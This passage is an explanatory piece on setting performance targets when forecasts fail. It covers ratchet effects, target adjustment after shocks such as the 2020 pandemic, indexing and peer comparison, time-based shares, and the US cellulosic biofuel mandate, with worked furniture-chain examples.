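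If the southern region used these rates, one lucky year would distort its targets for longer than one unlucky year. If expected sales stay at 100 but good luck raises actual sales to 110, the next target is about 108, which the manager has a 22 per cent chance of reaching. If she then has an ordinary year and sells 100, the target falls to 104 and her chance is still only 35 per cent. If bad luck instead reduces sales to 90, the target falls to 95 and her chance rises to 69 per cent, but after one ordinary year her chance is back to 54 per cent.

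A real committee would also notice that analysts expected no further growth, which would reduce the error. Kim and colleagues suggest that bad luck may fade sooner than good luck, so the asymmetry may be good forecasting. They also suggest that boards may keep targets high after a bad year as a punishment, in which case the lower odds of meeting them are intentional.

The southern manager has most reason to hold back sales once they pass 110, because her bonus stops rising there. If another point of sales raises next year's target by 0.78 points, and the threshold and maximum move with it, her average bonus next year falls by nearly €900. Between 100 and 110, an extra point earns her €2,000 this year, so she usually still gains from it.

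Kwon and colleagues cite a study of retail stores in which managers who had done well for three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. *Compensation goals and firm performance* reports that companies that narrowly beat one target were about 9 percentage points more likely than others to meet the next. This fits the idea that they had avoided a large increase in their next target, although the other companies include some that had missed badly and might be expected to struggle again.

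A company can counter the ratchet effect by promising not to use everything it learns from a good year when it sets later targets. A manager who believes the promise can do her best without making her future targets harder. Kwon and colleagues cite evidence that some companies act as if they had made this promise, since they are slow to raise the targets of managers who perform well and quicker to lower them after a bad result. Kim and colleagues explain easy targets similarly. A board that wants a capable executive to share good news has to let her benefit from it, so her target may be higher than other executives' and still be easier for her to reach.

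That could explain why companies tend to beat targets even after predictable increases. It would also mean that a board was knowingly setting targets below its best forecast. One drawback of the promise is that lucky managers keep their easy targets, just as talented managers do. Kwon and colleagues also point out that a committee that ignores past results has more need of other information, including the analysts' forecasts that managers may be trying to lower.

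### Hard targets late in the year

A target that has little effect on effort in January can have a large effect in December. Matějka and Ray's model predicts this because a little extra effort is more likely to decide whether the target is met when less luck is still to come. The next table shows how much one more point of sales adds to the southern manager's chance of reaching 100, if luck arrives evenly through the year.

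| Start of | Spread still to come | Added chance if she expects 100 | Added chance if she expects 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
| October | 5 | 8.0 points | 1.1 points |
| December | 2.9 | 13.8 points | 0.03 points |

In January she has some reason to try whether she expects to finish at 90 or 100. By December an extra sale matters a lot if she is on course to meet the target, but hardly at all if she is 10 points behind.

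Kim and colleagues looked for this effect in companies' quarterly profits. They calculated the share of annual profit that each company usually earned in each quarter, then checked whether an unusually good or bad third quarter was followed by the opposite in the fourth. Some reversal is inevitable because the four shares must add up to 100 per cent, so they measured only the reversal beyond what they saw earlier in the year. For each percentage point that the third-quarter share was above or below its usual level, the fourth-quarter share moved an extra 0.35 points the other way if the year's target had been moderately difficult, and an extra 0.16 points if it had been very easy or very hard.

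The difference supports the prediction that moderately difficult targets change behaviour most, but much of the change was not extra effort. The reversal was stronger after a good third quarter than after a bad one, which suggests that executives who were ahead held profit back, as the ratchet effect would lead them to. Sales and cash flow showed similar reversals, so accounting choices probably don't explain all of them.

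Over a whole year, companies with harder targets earned more than expected, but the following year they earned less than expected and their shares also did worse. If some of the extra profit was taken from the following year, the next target becomes harder to meet, because the good result raises the target and less profit is left to meet it.

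## Should a target be changed after its forecast has failed?

By July the furniture chain's board can see that rain has ruined the season and that its northern manager will almost certainly miss her target. The board can hold her to the target or adjust after the fact, by lowering it or by paying her despite the miss. Either policy can leave her with no reason to work hard.

Suppose a manager's bonus is worth 100, and she will work hard if doing so adds more than 15 to the bonus she can expect. Hard work raises her chance of meeting the target from 40 to 60 per cent, which adds 20, so she makes the effort.

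If the board forgives half of all misses, whatever their cause, she collects the bonus 80 per cent of the time when she works hard (60 per cent from successes and 20 per cent from forgiven misses) and 70 per cent of the time when she doesn't. Hard work then adds 10 percentage points to her chance of a bonus, which is too little to make it worthwhile, so she stops working hard. Forgiving a share f of misses multiplies the gain from effort by 1 − f. In this example, hard work is worthwhile for her only if the board forgives no more than a quarter of misses.

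Now suppose the board never forgives a missed target, and a shock cuts her chance of meeting it to 6 per cent with effort and 5 per cent without. Effort adds 1 percentage point, so she again stops trying.

| Situation | Chance of the bonus with effort | Chance without effort | Gain from effort (cost 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, no forgiveness | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Ordinary year, half of misses forgiven | 80% | 70% | 10 |
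| Shock, target unchanged | 6% | 5% | 1 |
| Shock, bonus paid regardless | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Shock, target lowered to restore the odds | 60% | 40% | 20 |

Lowering a target because the manager missed it gives her a reason to work less, since working less makes a miss more likely. Tying the change to an outside shock, such as rain, avoids this problem because she can't cause the shock. Even after a shock, paying her whether or not she meets the target does no more for effort than keeping the original target. Lowering the target encourages effort because she still has to reach it.

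The fear of a shock can also reduce her effort. Suppose she must decide in January how hard to work all year, and she sees a 30 per cent chance of a ruinous summer. If the board never adjusts targets, the expected gain from effort is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 1 = 14.3, slightly too little to justify it, so she would not try even in a year that turned out dry. If the board promised to restore the odds after a shock, the gain would stay at 20.

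The board will find it hard to tell the cases apart. Sales may be low partly because of the rain and partly because the manager ordered ugly chairs, and she knows more about the chairs than the board does. Forgiving her also does harm later, when she and her colleagues expect the board to forgive them again. That harm is hard to see at the end of the year, because she has already done her work for that year.

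### Resetting stock options

American companies faced the same problem with stock options. An option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. She profits only if the share price rises above the exercise price, which therefore works much like a target. If the share price falls a lot, the company can reset the option by lowering the exercise price.

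Suppose an option is granted at $50 and the share price then falls to $20. The figures below come from the standard Black–Scholes option-pricing formula, assuming five years to expiry, annual volatility of 40 per cent, and no interest or dividends.

| | Value of the option | Gain if the share rises by $1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the grant: share $50, exercise price $50 | $17.30 | $0.67 |
| After the fall, no reset | $2.10 | $0.28 |
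| After the fall, exercise price reset to $20 | $6.90 | $0.67 |

The reset restores the executive's reward for each extra dollar on the share price, but she has still lost $10 of the original $17, so she keeps some reason to avoid the fall in the first place. Shareholders who bought at $50 get no such help, so many of them dislike the practice.

*On the Optimality of Resetting Executive Stock Options* (Acharya, John and Sundaram, 2000) models a trade-off in which expecting a reset weakens executives' incentives at first, but resetting improves them after bad news. In most cases, the best policy in the model allows some resetting, even when judged from the day of the grant. That conclusion is less persuasive where executives can influence the decision, because a reset then depends on their bargaining power as well as on events.

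*Altering the Terms of Executive Stock Options* (Brenner, Sundaram and Yermack, 2000) found that companies were more likely to reset the terms of their executives' options if they were small, and that resetting tended to follow poor performance even after allowing for how the industry had done. If boards had been correcting only for common shocks, doing worse than the rest of the industry should have made little difference. Some of these companies may have had bad luck of their own, such as a failed drug trial, but boards seem to have been responding more to the missed target itself than to a shock that caused it.

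### Pay for luck

Economists have looked for the same failing in executive pay as a whole. They call the part of pay that rises and falls with events outside the executive's control "pay for luck". To measure it, they usually estimate how closely a company's results follow outside forces, such as industry returns, and treat the part of the results that those forces predict as luck. Then they check how pay responds to that part.

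Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, used the oil price to identify gains due to luck at oil companies, and also used exchange rates and industry averages to measure luck. Chief executives' pay responded about as strongly to lucky gains as to gains in general.

Such a link can hurt executives as well as help them. Garvey and Milbourn (2003), in *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation*, point out that an executive whose pay follows the market up and down bears a risk and can expect only the usual return for it. She benefits if the board removes the market's effect only when the market has fallen. In their draft, which a journal published in 2006, they estimated that the average executive lost 25 per cent less pay from bad luck than she gained from good luck.

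Such one-sided treatment could be worth about €7,000 a year to the chain's southern manager. With her payout curve, she averages €7,700 in wet years and €36,300 in dry ones, or €22,000 a year if the two are equally common. If a board lowered her target in wet years to restore the intended odds but left it alone in dry ones, her average would rise to about €29,000. If the board also raised the target in dry years, she would average €21,600.

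Later evidence casts doubt on whether boards are so one-sided. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, counted at least 17 choices a researcher has to make in this kind of study, such as which companies to include in the industry and whether to use monthly or annual returns. They tried more than 200 combinations of these choices on American data from 1992 to 2014. Fewer than 3 per cent showed a statistically significant asymmetry in executives' favour at the 10 per cent level, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. They could reproduce the earlier result with the earlier method, but it disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014 and after small changes to the method. They also found no asymmetry at companies with weak boards.

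That is strong evidence against a large, general bias. It is weaker evidence about bonus targets, because Daniel and colleagues measured total pay, including salary and share awards. A board could relax a bonus target in a bad year without changing total pay enough to detect. Symmetry also doesn't show that paying for luck is sensible. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* offers one defence, which applies to companies that can choose whether to pay a bonus. These companies may find it easier to keep their promises in lucky years, so paying more in those years can be reasonable.

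### What boards changed in 2020

The pandemic was a common shock, and it arrived just after many American boards had approved their targets for the year. Kesner, Pace and Sinkular (2020) add in *Evolving Compensation Responses to the Global Pandemic* that many of the worst-hit companies were partway through three-year plans for 2018–2020 and 2019–2021.

Few boards changed their targets straight away. For *Sharing the Pain*, Gordon, Larcker and Yu (2020) searched the filings of the Russell 3000, an index of most large and medium-sized listed American companies, for the first half of 2020. They found that 502 companies had changed the pay of their chief executive or directors, mostly by cutting salaries or fees. Only 92 changed annual bonuses, and 44 reduced current or previous payments. Twenty lowered the current year's targets, eight replaced them with a payment for staying, and three left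 the bonus to the board's discretion. About 60 per cent of the changes to bonuses and long-term awards clearly reduced their value to the executive.

However, most boards decide bonuses after the year ends, and the later evidence tends to support the opposite conclusion. Pearl Meyer's *COVID-19 Retrospective* (2021) covers 87 of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Boards adjusted annual plan outcomes at 30 per cent of these companies and long-term plan outcomes at 10 per cent, raising payouts more often than lowering them.

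Kesner, Bright and Pappas (2021), in *How the COVID-19 Pandemic Influenced Incentive Plans*, report that the vast majority of companies that adjusted annual bonuses still paid less than the target amount. Most boards did not change long-term plans that were still running, partly because they could not predict the next year or two any better than before. They also expected criticism and would have had to disclose the extra value of any award they changed.

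Some boards dropped the worst months from the pay calculation. The restaurant chain Chipotle left out March, April and May. NZ Herald reported that, according to ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, Chipotle's changes raised its chief executive's pay by $23.6 million to $38 million. Darden Restaurants excluded the same three months, but its chief executive's package still fell from $10.7 million to $8.7 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *CEOs sail through pandemic with compensation largely intact* (2020). The railway Union Pacific removed the second quarter, and its chief executive earned about 10 per cent more than in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Investors revolt against executive pay in record numbers*.

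Removing months from a target can more than compensate executives for a shock. Suppose expected sales in the southern region are 25 each quarter, with a standard deviation of 5, and the quarters vary independently. The manager has an even chance of reaching an annual target of 100. If the board waits until December, drops her worst quarter and asks for 75 from the other three, her chance rises to roughly three in four, although no shock has occurred. Choosing the months by the dates of a government closure order would avoid this advantage, but it would still ignore how well she managed during the closure, when management may have mattered most.

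The vehicle-parts maker Meritor left its original bonus plan in place, though Gordon and colleagues describe it as unlikely to pay. The company added a second plan, with goals executives could reach, that rewarded cutting costs and preserving cash. If executives also met the original targets, the second bonus would shrink by a dollar for every dollar they earned from the first.

Mangen (2016), in *Implications of economic shocks for CEO performance evaluation*, studied American CEO pay from 1992 to 2013 and found that boards also relied less on objective measures after earlier shocks, returning to them over time. Her explanation is that a shock leaves boards without the information they need to judge executives by numbers. That is a reason to use discretion at the end of the year, when the board knows more, but a new mid-year target gives managers something to aim for in the remaining months.

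A board can also compensate executives without changing a target. Carter, Lynch and Peng, in *Covid-19 Motivated Changes to Executive Compensation*, compared 482 companies that cut the chief executive's salary with 3,059 that did not. Total pay fell more at the companies that made cuts, but they also granted shares and options at low prices, whose later rise in value outweighed the lost salary. Balogh, Wright and Zein (2026), in *Does Stakeholder Outrage Determine Executive Pay?*, found that total pay did not fall for chief executives who announced salary cuts, because boards moved pay into less visible forms. The two studies' findings on total pay in the year of the cut differ, perhaps because they used different companies and comparisons. Both imply that a count of relaxed targets understates the help executives received.

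### Retention and the shareholders' vote

Boards most often defended these changes by saying they needed to keep and motivate their executives. Norwegian Cruise Line's sales fell by about 80 per cent, which put its earnings target far out of reach. Financial Advisor reported that the board paid executive bonuses anyway and gave the chief executive another $8.8 million in cash and shares to stay through 2023.

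The argument has some force. After the shock in the first example, the manager can expect a bonus of about 5, while a rival that set a new target with the original odds could offer her 60, or 45 after the cost of effort. But a common shock hurts rivals as well, and few cruise lines were competing for chief executives in October 2020. Amore and Schwenen found in *The Value of Luck in the Labor Market for CEOs* that lucky chief executives were more likely to move to a new company and earned more there. This supports paying for good luck. If bad luck makes outside offers worse, there is less reason to shield executives from a downturn that affects everyone, unless they could move to an industry that is doing well.

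A retention award gives an executive a reason to stay, but it doesn't motivate her to work towards a target she has no hope of reaching. Lowering the target can encourage her to stay and motivate her, but it makes the next target less credible.

Investors objected that boards were changing executives' targets while other employees bore the losses. *Investor opposition to U.S. CEO pay at its highest ever* (DiNapoli, 2021) reported their concern that this demoralised staff who had no such protection. An investment director at Calpers, the Californian public pension fund, told The Irish Times that the adjustments lacked symmetry. Norway's sovereign wealth fund objects to performance awards more broadly, according to A&O Shearman's *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026). It says boards often use discretion during the performance period, which makes the targets less rigorous, but without adjustments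 executives may leave once they expect to miss. The fund prefers executives to hold shares for the long term, which avoids the need for a target.

American shareholders can express such objections in a non-binding say-on-pay vote. By late May 2021, DiNapoli reported, they had rejected pay at a record 14 S&P 500 companies. By June they had rejected it at 37 companies in the Russell 3000, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2021 Say on Pay Failures Partly Due to Covid-19 Related Pay Actions* (2021) attributes ten of those rejections partly to pandemic-related changes to pay.

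Pearl Meyer found that boards lost shareholder votes on executive pay far more often at companies that had raised payouts, and support tended to be lower where the increase was larger. Some shareholders may have been voting against poor results or large share awards, which often accompanied the adjustments. Most boards faced little resistance. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic’s Fleeting and Lasting Impact on Executive Compensation*, Kesner, Pappas and colleagues put average support across the Russell 3000 at 92.2 per cent for the year to November 2021 and counted 62 defeats.

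The targets that boards set for 2021 were, by contrast, too low. With little idea of what to expect, many companies seem to have chosen cautious figures, and business then recovered faster than they had forecast. Among the 319 companies in the same memo that had reported by mid-March 2022, annual bonuses averaged 148 per cent of the target amount, and four companies in five paid more than target. A board that had lowered its 2020 target because of events outside management's control had the same reason to reduce a windfall bonus in 2021. The 148 per cent average already reflects any such reductions, so they were probably few or small.

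## Can a target be written to move with events?

A board can write into the plan in January how the target will change with rainfall. If it waits until December to decide how much the rain mattered, it will already know whom its decision helps. With a rule set in January, the manager knows all year how her target will be adjusted, and the same rule raises it in a dry summer.

The economist Bengt Holmström worked out which events belong in such a rule. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), he modelled an owner who sees a manager's results but not her effort. He showed that any further information about her effort, however imperfect, can make them both better off if her pay takes account of it. This is called the informativeness principle, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes it as one of the few general results in its field.

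Rainfall passes the test, because sales of 88 suggest more effort in a wet summer than in a dry one. Some facts about the result fail it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström gives the example of insurance against break-ins. If a householder's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not the size of the loss, then the size of the loss gives no further evidence about her precautions once a break-in has happened. The insurer should therefore make her pay a fixed sum towards any break-in and cover the rest.

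The principle seems to conflict with an accounting rule that people should be judged only on what they control, since no manager controls the rain. Holmström replies that a manager's sales already depend on the rain. Allowing for it brings the measure closer to what she does control.

### Taking the rain out of the target

Suppose sales in the southern region follow

sales = e + s + n

where e is what the manager's effort would produce in an average year (here 100), s is a common shock such as the weather, and n is the region's own luck. The shock has a spread of 8 and the region's luck a spread of 6. Independent spreads combine through their squares, so the total is √(64 + 36) = 10, the figure finance used for this region before.

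A target of 100 + s moves with the shock, so whether she meets it depends only on the region's own luck, which has a spread of 6. After a shock of −15, expected sales are 85. Her chance of reaching a fixed target of 100 falls from 50 per cent to 0.6 per cent, but her chance of reaching the adjusted target of 85 is still 50 per cent.

No real index measures a shock exactly. Suppose a formula based on rainfall typically misjudges the effect on sales by 4 points. The weight that leaves the smallest spread is then

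k = variance of the shock ÷ (variance of the shock + variance of the error) = 64 ÷ (64 + 16) = 0.8

Extreme readings tend to be partly error, so a reading of −15 suggests a true shock of about −12, and the target should fall by 12.

| Target | Spread left | Chance of success after a shock of −15 | After a shock of +15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 0.6% | 99% |
| Exact index, full weight | 6.0 | 50% | 50% |
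| Exact index, half weight | 7.2 | 11% | 89% |
| Imperfect index, 0.8 weight | 7.0 | 33% | 67% |
| Imperfect index, full weight | 7.2 | 50% | 50% |

A board that mainly wants to keep the odds of meeting the target steady after a large shock could apply even the imperfect index in full, since the spread grows only from 7.0 to 7.2.

Indexing can also make the bonus cheaper. With a spread of 6, one more point of expected sales raises the manager's chance of reaching 100 by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 4.0 under the fixed target. An all-or-nothing bonus of €12,000 would therefore reward effort about as much as €20,000 did before.

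For a very hard target the effect reverses, because the manager needs luck to reach it. If she expects 100 and the target is 112, another point of sales adds 1.9 percentage points to her chance of reaching it when the spread is 10, but only 0.9 when the spread is 6. Chaigneau and Edmans (2014) found a similar effect in a model of stock options, where less noise can reduce effort. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014), a later version written with Gottlieb, argues that precision may sometimes be worth so little that companies are right to leave luck in executives' pay.

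Indexing also commits the company to paying bonuses in bad years. After the shock of −15, the region sells €1.5 million less than planned, but the manager still has an even chance of her full bonus.

### Using rivals as the index

Relative targets work because each rival's result reflects the common shock plus its own luck, and the luck partly cancels in the average. If luck has a spread of 8 at each of four similar chains, their average misses the shock by about 8 ÷ √4 = 4, which is as good as the rainfall formula. The company also doesn't have to guess in January whether rain, a strike or a pandemic will cause the year's trouble.

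Peer comparison has become common in American executive pay. Gong, Li and Shin (2011), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Related Peer Groups in Executive Compensation Contracts*, found it at about a quarter of S&P 1500 companies in their first filings under the 2006 disclosure rules. Tsui's dissertation compares that figure with other researchers' early estimates of 18 and 35 per cent. Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans (2021), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Peer Group Opportunity Set*, found that the share of chief executives in their data whose pay plans used peer comparison rose from 20 per cent in 2006 to 55 per cent in 2018.

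To test how well peers capture shocks, Bloomfield and colleagues built an algorithm that searched each company's possible peers for the group whose share returns had moved most closely with its own. They then measured the correlation between the company's returns and the group's over the next 36 months, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. For companies that compared themselves with peers, the correlation was 0.54 with the groups they had chosen and 0.50 with the algorithm's groups. For companies that made no peer comparison, the correlation with the algorithm's groups was only 0.36. Cho (2020) likewise found that companies rely more on relative targets when good peers are available.

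These correlations are well below the one assumed in the furniture example. If the company gives its peers the best possible weight, a correlation of r leaves √(1 − r²) of the original spread. A spread of 10 falls to 8.4 at a correlation of 0.54 and to 9.3 at 0.36. Subtracting the peers' return from the company's own reduces the spread less. If the peer group's average return varies 70 per cent as much as the company's, subtraction leaves a spread of 8.6 at 0.54 and 9.9 at 0.36. So a company whose returns correlate weakly with its peers' gains almost nothing from a relative target and has good reason to do without one.

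Some boards also seem to choose peers that are easy to beat. Bloomfield and colleagues found that companies whose peer groups captured shocks much less well than the algorithm's tended to beat their chosen peers more often than they would have beaten the algorithm's. The pattern was strongest where governance was weak. Most companies' peer groups were about as good as the algorithm's, so only a minority of boards seem to do this.

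Using a public index such as the S&P 500 would stop a board from hand-picking weak rivals. But Bloomfield and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such indexes capture less of the shock than chosen peers do, and that companies choose them to increase the value of awards. They offer a more innocent explanation themselves, which is that companies that use an index are less likely to have good peers available. A board could reduce suspicion by publishing a selection rule before the period starts and keeping to it.

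A selection rule doesn't stop managers from hurting the rivals on the list. A manager whose bonus depends on beating two other chains might start a price war that loses her own company money, as long as the rivals lose more. Bloomfield and colleagues found that companies that had good peers available but didn't use them for comparison were typically in concentrated industries, where sabotage is easier. Holmström warns that colleagues who are compared with each other may cooperate less or may collude. For example, a northern manager has little reason to lend stock to the southern manager she is judged against.

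Relative targets based on profit need rivals that keep their accounts in a similar way. *Financial Reporting Comparability and Accounting-Based Relative Performance Evaluation* found evidence that companies use the earnings of peers with comparable accounts as a benchmark for chief executives' cash pay. Huddleston (2026), in *Flexible incentive-plan goal setting in volatile markets*, an article for WTW, adds that companies often report adjusted profits, which are harder to compare.

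### Formulas for prices and exchange rates

A company without suitable rivals can tie a target to a published price or exchange rate. The wording of the formula affects what managers do. Suppose the southern manager has a profit target, the plan assumes she will buy 10,000 teak benches at €100 each, and the price rises to €130.

The company could lower her profit target by €300,000, the extra cost of the planned purchases, however many benches she buys. This protects her from the forecast error, but each teak bench still costs her region €130, so she gains by switching to metal ones at €115. If the formula instead charges her €100 for every teak bench she buys, she has no reason to switch, although switching would save the company €15 a bench.

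Holmström has this kind of distortion in mind when he advises against fully removing the oil price from oil executives' pay, because their investment decisions should depend on it. Basing the formula on planned quantities solves the problem within the year, but if the manager is still selling teak, next year's plan will contain a new allowance for it. Over several years, she has less reason than the owners to drop a product that has become too expensive.

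### Wider ranges

Pay consultants also propose designs that need no index. FW Cook's *Getting Goal Setting Right* suggests widening the range below the target, for example from 5 to 10 per cent, so that executives lose less pay for a shortfall. In FW Cook's surveys, the median profit threshold moved from 8 per cent below target in the 2019 edition to 10 per cent below in the 2022 edition. Huddleston suggests that companies can widen the range below the target without widening it above.

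The company might lower the southern region's threshold from 90 to 80 and still pay €10,000 for reaching it. After a shock of −15, this would raise the manager's average bonus from about €2,700 to €10,800. Another point of sales would be worth €880 to her, up from €680. Her chance of reaching 100 would still be under 1 per cent.

When the forecast is right, the protection raises the average bonus from €21,600 to €24,100 and lowers the reward for another point of sales from €1,270 to €980. Paying less at the new threshold would save money but give her less help after a shock.

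Both consultancies also propose a target zone instead of a single figure. In Huddleston's example, any revenue between $980 million and $1.02 billion earns the target bonus. This avoids false precision, but extra revenue inside the zone earns the executive nothing. FW Cook adds that a range can soften the disclosure that this year's goal is lower than last year's, which might otherwise draw scrutiny from proxy advisers, the firms that advise shareholders on voting. Shareholders might object to a range for that reason.

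### Shorter periods

A forecast has less time to go wrong over six months than over a year. If the company gave the southern manager a separate target for each half of the year and rain ruined the spring, she would lose the first bonus but start July with even odds of earning the second.

The drawback of half-yearly targets is that more of each bonus depends on luck. Half a year's expected sales are 50 with a spread of about 7, or 14 per cent of the total, compared with 10 per cent over a full year. The manager also faces the ratchet effect twice a year, because a good spring can raise her autumn target. She may also pull sales forward from July into June. Holmström makes the related point that letting executives sell their shares too soon encourages short-term thinking.

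Shorter periods also help only if somebody revises the forecast between them. The company that planned to grow by 20 per cent a year, when the true rate was 10, had a 7 per cent chance of meeting its three-year target. If it instead sets a new target each year from the latest result but still assumes 20 per cent growth, it has a 19 per cent chance of meeting each one. Its chances become even only if it lowers the assumed growth rate to 10 per cent.

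### Reviews planned in advance

The furniture company could set an adjustable target that is reviewed if high or low summer rainfall moves expected sales by more than 12 points. With a shock spread of 8, this would happen in about 13 per cent of years. A committee whose members have no stake in the bonus could then reset the target, with instructions to restore even odds of meeting it.

Such a trigger treats managers with similar shocks very differently. A manager hit by a shock of −11 keeps the original target and has a 3 per cent chance of meeting it, while one hit by a shock slightly worse than −12 gets a new target and a 50 per cent chance. This is unfair, but a manager can't exploit it as she could a trigger based on her own sales.

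Even a careful procedure may not satisfy shareholders. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser, opposed the pay proposals of 10 per cent of S&P 500 companies in 2025. According to EIN Presswire's *What 2025 ISS Say on Pay Opposition May Signal*, changes to incentive plans partway through the period were among its main reasons. A clause written in advance at least lets a board show that it followed its own rules. But if the clause covers any "exceptional circumstances", it protects shareholders little more than letting the board decide afterwards.

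### Declining industries and unforeseen shocks

A target tied to an industry index falls whether the industry is having a bad summer or is in long-term decline. If the market for printed directories shrinks by 15 per cent a year, a publisher's relative target shrinks with it, so a chief executive who runs the business slightly better than her rivals can earn a bonus every year. After five years the market has lost more than half its sales, and shareholders might have done far better if she had moved their money elsewhere.

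This objection matters little for a regional manager, who can't choose her industry, but it is serious for a chief executive, whose job includes leaving declining markets. The board could index the chief executive's target at half weight, so that she bears some of the decline. In the furniture example, this still cuts the spread from 10 to 7.2, but it leaves only an 11 per cent chance of success after a shock of −15. The board could instead index only shocks it expects to be temporary, such as weather, though it may not know at the time which ones will be.

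Complexity is another drawback, and the informativeness principle doesn't account for it. A manager who can't work out how another sale affects her bonus is unlikely to respond to the incentive, and shareholders may suspect that a long formula hides something. A simple rule can provide much of the benefit. The rainfall formula, despite its errors, cuts the spread from 10 to 7, and a perfect index would only cut it to 6.

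A formula also covers only the events its authors foresaw. One that adjusts a sales target for rainfall, for example, would not have accounted for shops closing in the pandemic. A relative target can remain fair after a surprise that affects rivals equally, but FW Cook observes that the pandemic affected industries very differently and that later supply problems varied from company to company. A planned review can cover more events if the company words its trigger broadly enough, but the outcome then depends heavily on the people who conduct it. A company could reasonably use a formula for the shocks it knows well and a review for the rest.

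### Replacing the target with long-held shares

A company that doesn't trust its forecasts can drop the target and grant an executive time-based shares, which she receives after a set number of years if she is still employed, whatever the results. If the share price falls by 15 per cent, a €20,000 award is still worth €17,000, and she gains from any later rise. Time-based shares also address the objection about declining industries, because she loses money along with the other shareholders if she stays too long.

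Paying her in shares, however, leaves her pay fully exposed to luck, and she receives something even if she performs badly. Shares may also reward effort less. If the share price moved in proportion to sales, one more point of sales would add about €200 to a €20,000 award, compared with €1,270 under the southern region's payout curve. This option suits senior executives better, because a regional manager has little effect on the share price of a whole chain.

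*Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024) gives some theoretical support for paying people a share of the gains. It models an employer who knows the range of a worker's possible costs of effort but has no probabilities for them. If a contract works well for one set of costs, adding a fraction of the employer's net gain to the worker's pay makes it work reasonably well for the others. The model covers misjudged costs but doesn't address misjudged markets.

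Proxy advisers used to discourage American companies from relying on time-based shares. According to the consultancy Mercer, ISS expected most share awards to carry performance conditions. ISS changed its position on 25 November 2025 in *Americas Proxy Voting Guidelines Benchmark Policy Changes for 2026* (2025), which applies to meetings from 1 February 2026. Time-based shares may now make up most or all of an executive's share awards without counting against the company, if the wait for them is long enough. ISS said many institutional investors had raised concerns about performance awards, but it still counts well-designed ones in a company's favour.

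National Law Review's *ISS and Glass Lewis Release Compensation-Related Updates For 2026 Proxy Season* gives the general standard as a wait of at least five years from the grant before an executive can sell the shares. A&O Shearman explains that she can receive them after three or four years if she must keep at least 75 per cent of them, after tax, until the five years are up.

Investors are divided. Compensation Advisory Partners (2025) reported that in ISS's 2025 survey, 38 per cent supported a mix of the two kinds of award and 31 per cent said the answer depended on the industry. Nearly half wanted vesting or holding periods of five years or more in return for weaker performance requirements.

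WTW's *ISS announces its most consequential US compensation updates* (2025) suggests that companies unable to make reasonably informed long-term forecasts can now shift towards time-based awards. Few seem to have done so at once. A&O Shearman saw no drastic increase in such awards in the 2026 season. Amazon praised the new policy, but it already paid its executives mainly in shares that vest over five years or more. In *ISS and Glass Lewis 2026 Policy Updates* (2025), Compensation Advisory Partners expected most companies to keep performance conditions on at least half of their long-term awards, partly because investors regard these conditions as a safeguard against windfalls.

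British shareholders have been wary of similar changes. According to Glass Lewis' *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026), eight companies introduced hybrid plans, which combine time-based and performance-based shares. Most were in volatile or cyclical industries, where a three-year forecast is least reliable, and most of the proposals won less than 80 per cent of the vote.

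## What happened when laws fixed numbers on the strength of forecasts?

Legislators can rarely avoid setting a number, whereas a company that distrusts its forecasts can pay its executives in shares instead of setting a target. A fuel mandate has to specify a quantity, a limit on emissions has to specify a total, and a rule for the largest AI models has to define how large they are. Correcting a number in a statute usually takes another vote, so lawmakers often provide a quicker way. The US Congress told an agency to decide each year how much of a biofuel mandate to enforce. The European Union wrote a formula for its carbon market and gave the European Commission, its executive body, the power to amend the size threshold in its AI rules.

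### A mandate for a fuel nobody sold

In 2007 Congress required refiners and importers to buy growing amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from fibrous plant material such as switchgrass and farm waste. Nobody was making it on a commercial scale, but the law set targets of 100 million gallons for 2010 and 16 billion for 2022, which implies average growth of 53 per cent a year for twelve years. The industry had no record of past output from which to estimate that rate.

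The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, soon expected far less output than Congress had expected, but its forecasts were also too high. The table's figures come from the federal appeals court ruling in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Williams, 2013), except for the 2012 output, which comes from Open Legal Blog Archive's *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013).

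| Year | Volume in the 2007 law | EPA's forecast | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 million gallons | 5.0 million | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 million gallons | 6.6 million | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 million gallons | 8.7 million | 22,000 gallons |

(The law counts gallons by their energy content, as if they were ethanol. On that measure EPA's 2012 forecast was 10.45 million.)

Output grew later but never came near the plan. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Annual Standards* lists the volumes that the agency required after reductions as 33 million gallons in 2014, 230 million in 2016 and 630 million in 2022, which was 4 per cent of the 16 billion in the law. EPA later revised the 2020 requirement to match actual use, setting it at 510 million gallons, against 10.5 billion in the law.

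Even that comparison makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because it includes methane from decaying waste, which counts as cellulosic although it isn't a liquid fuel. According to a trade group quoted in Biofuels Digest's *EPA releases renewable fuel volumes*, this renewable natural gas consistently supplies more than 95 per cent of the fuel that counts towards the cellulosic target. The group has an interest in stressing its members' share. If the share was right for 2020, all other cellulosic fuel came to about 25 million gallons, or a quarter of 1 per cent of what Congress had planned.

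### The waiver and the court

Congress had allowed for a shortfall. By 30 November each year, EPA had to project the next year's cellulosic production, based on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. If the projection was below the volume in the law, EPA had to reduce the requirement to the projected amount. It also had to offer credits that refiners could buy instead of the fuel, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* explains. The binding target was therefore a one-year forecast, although the 16 billion gallons remained in the law.

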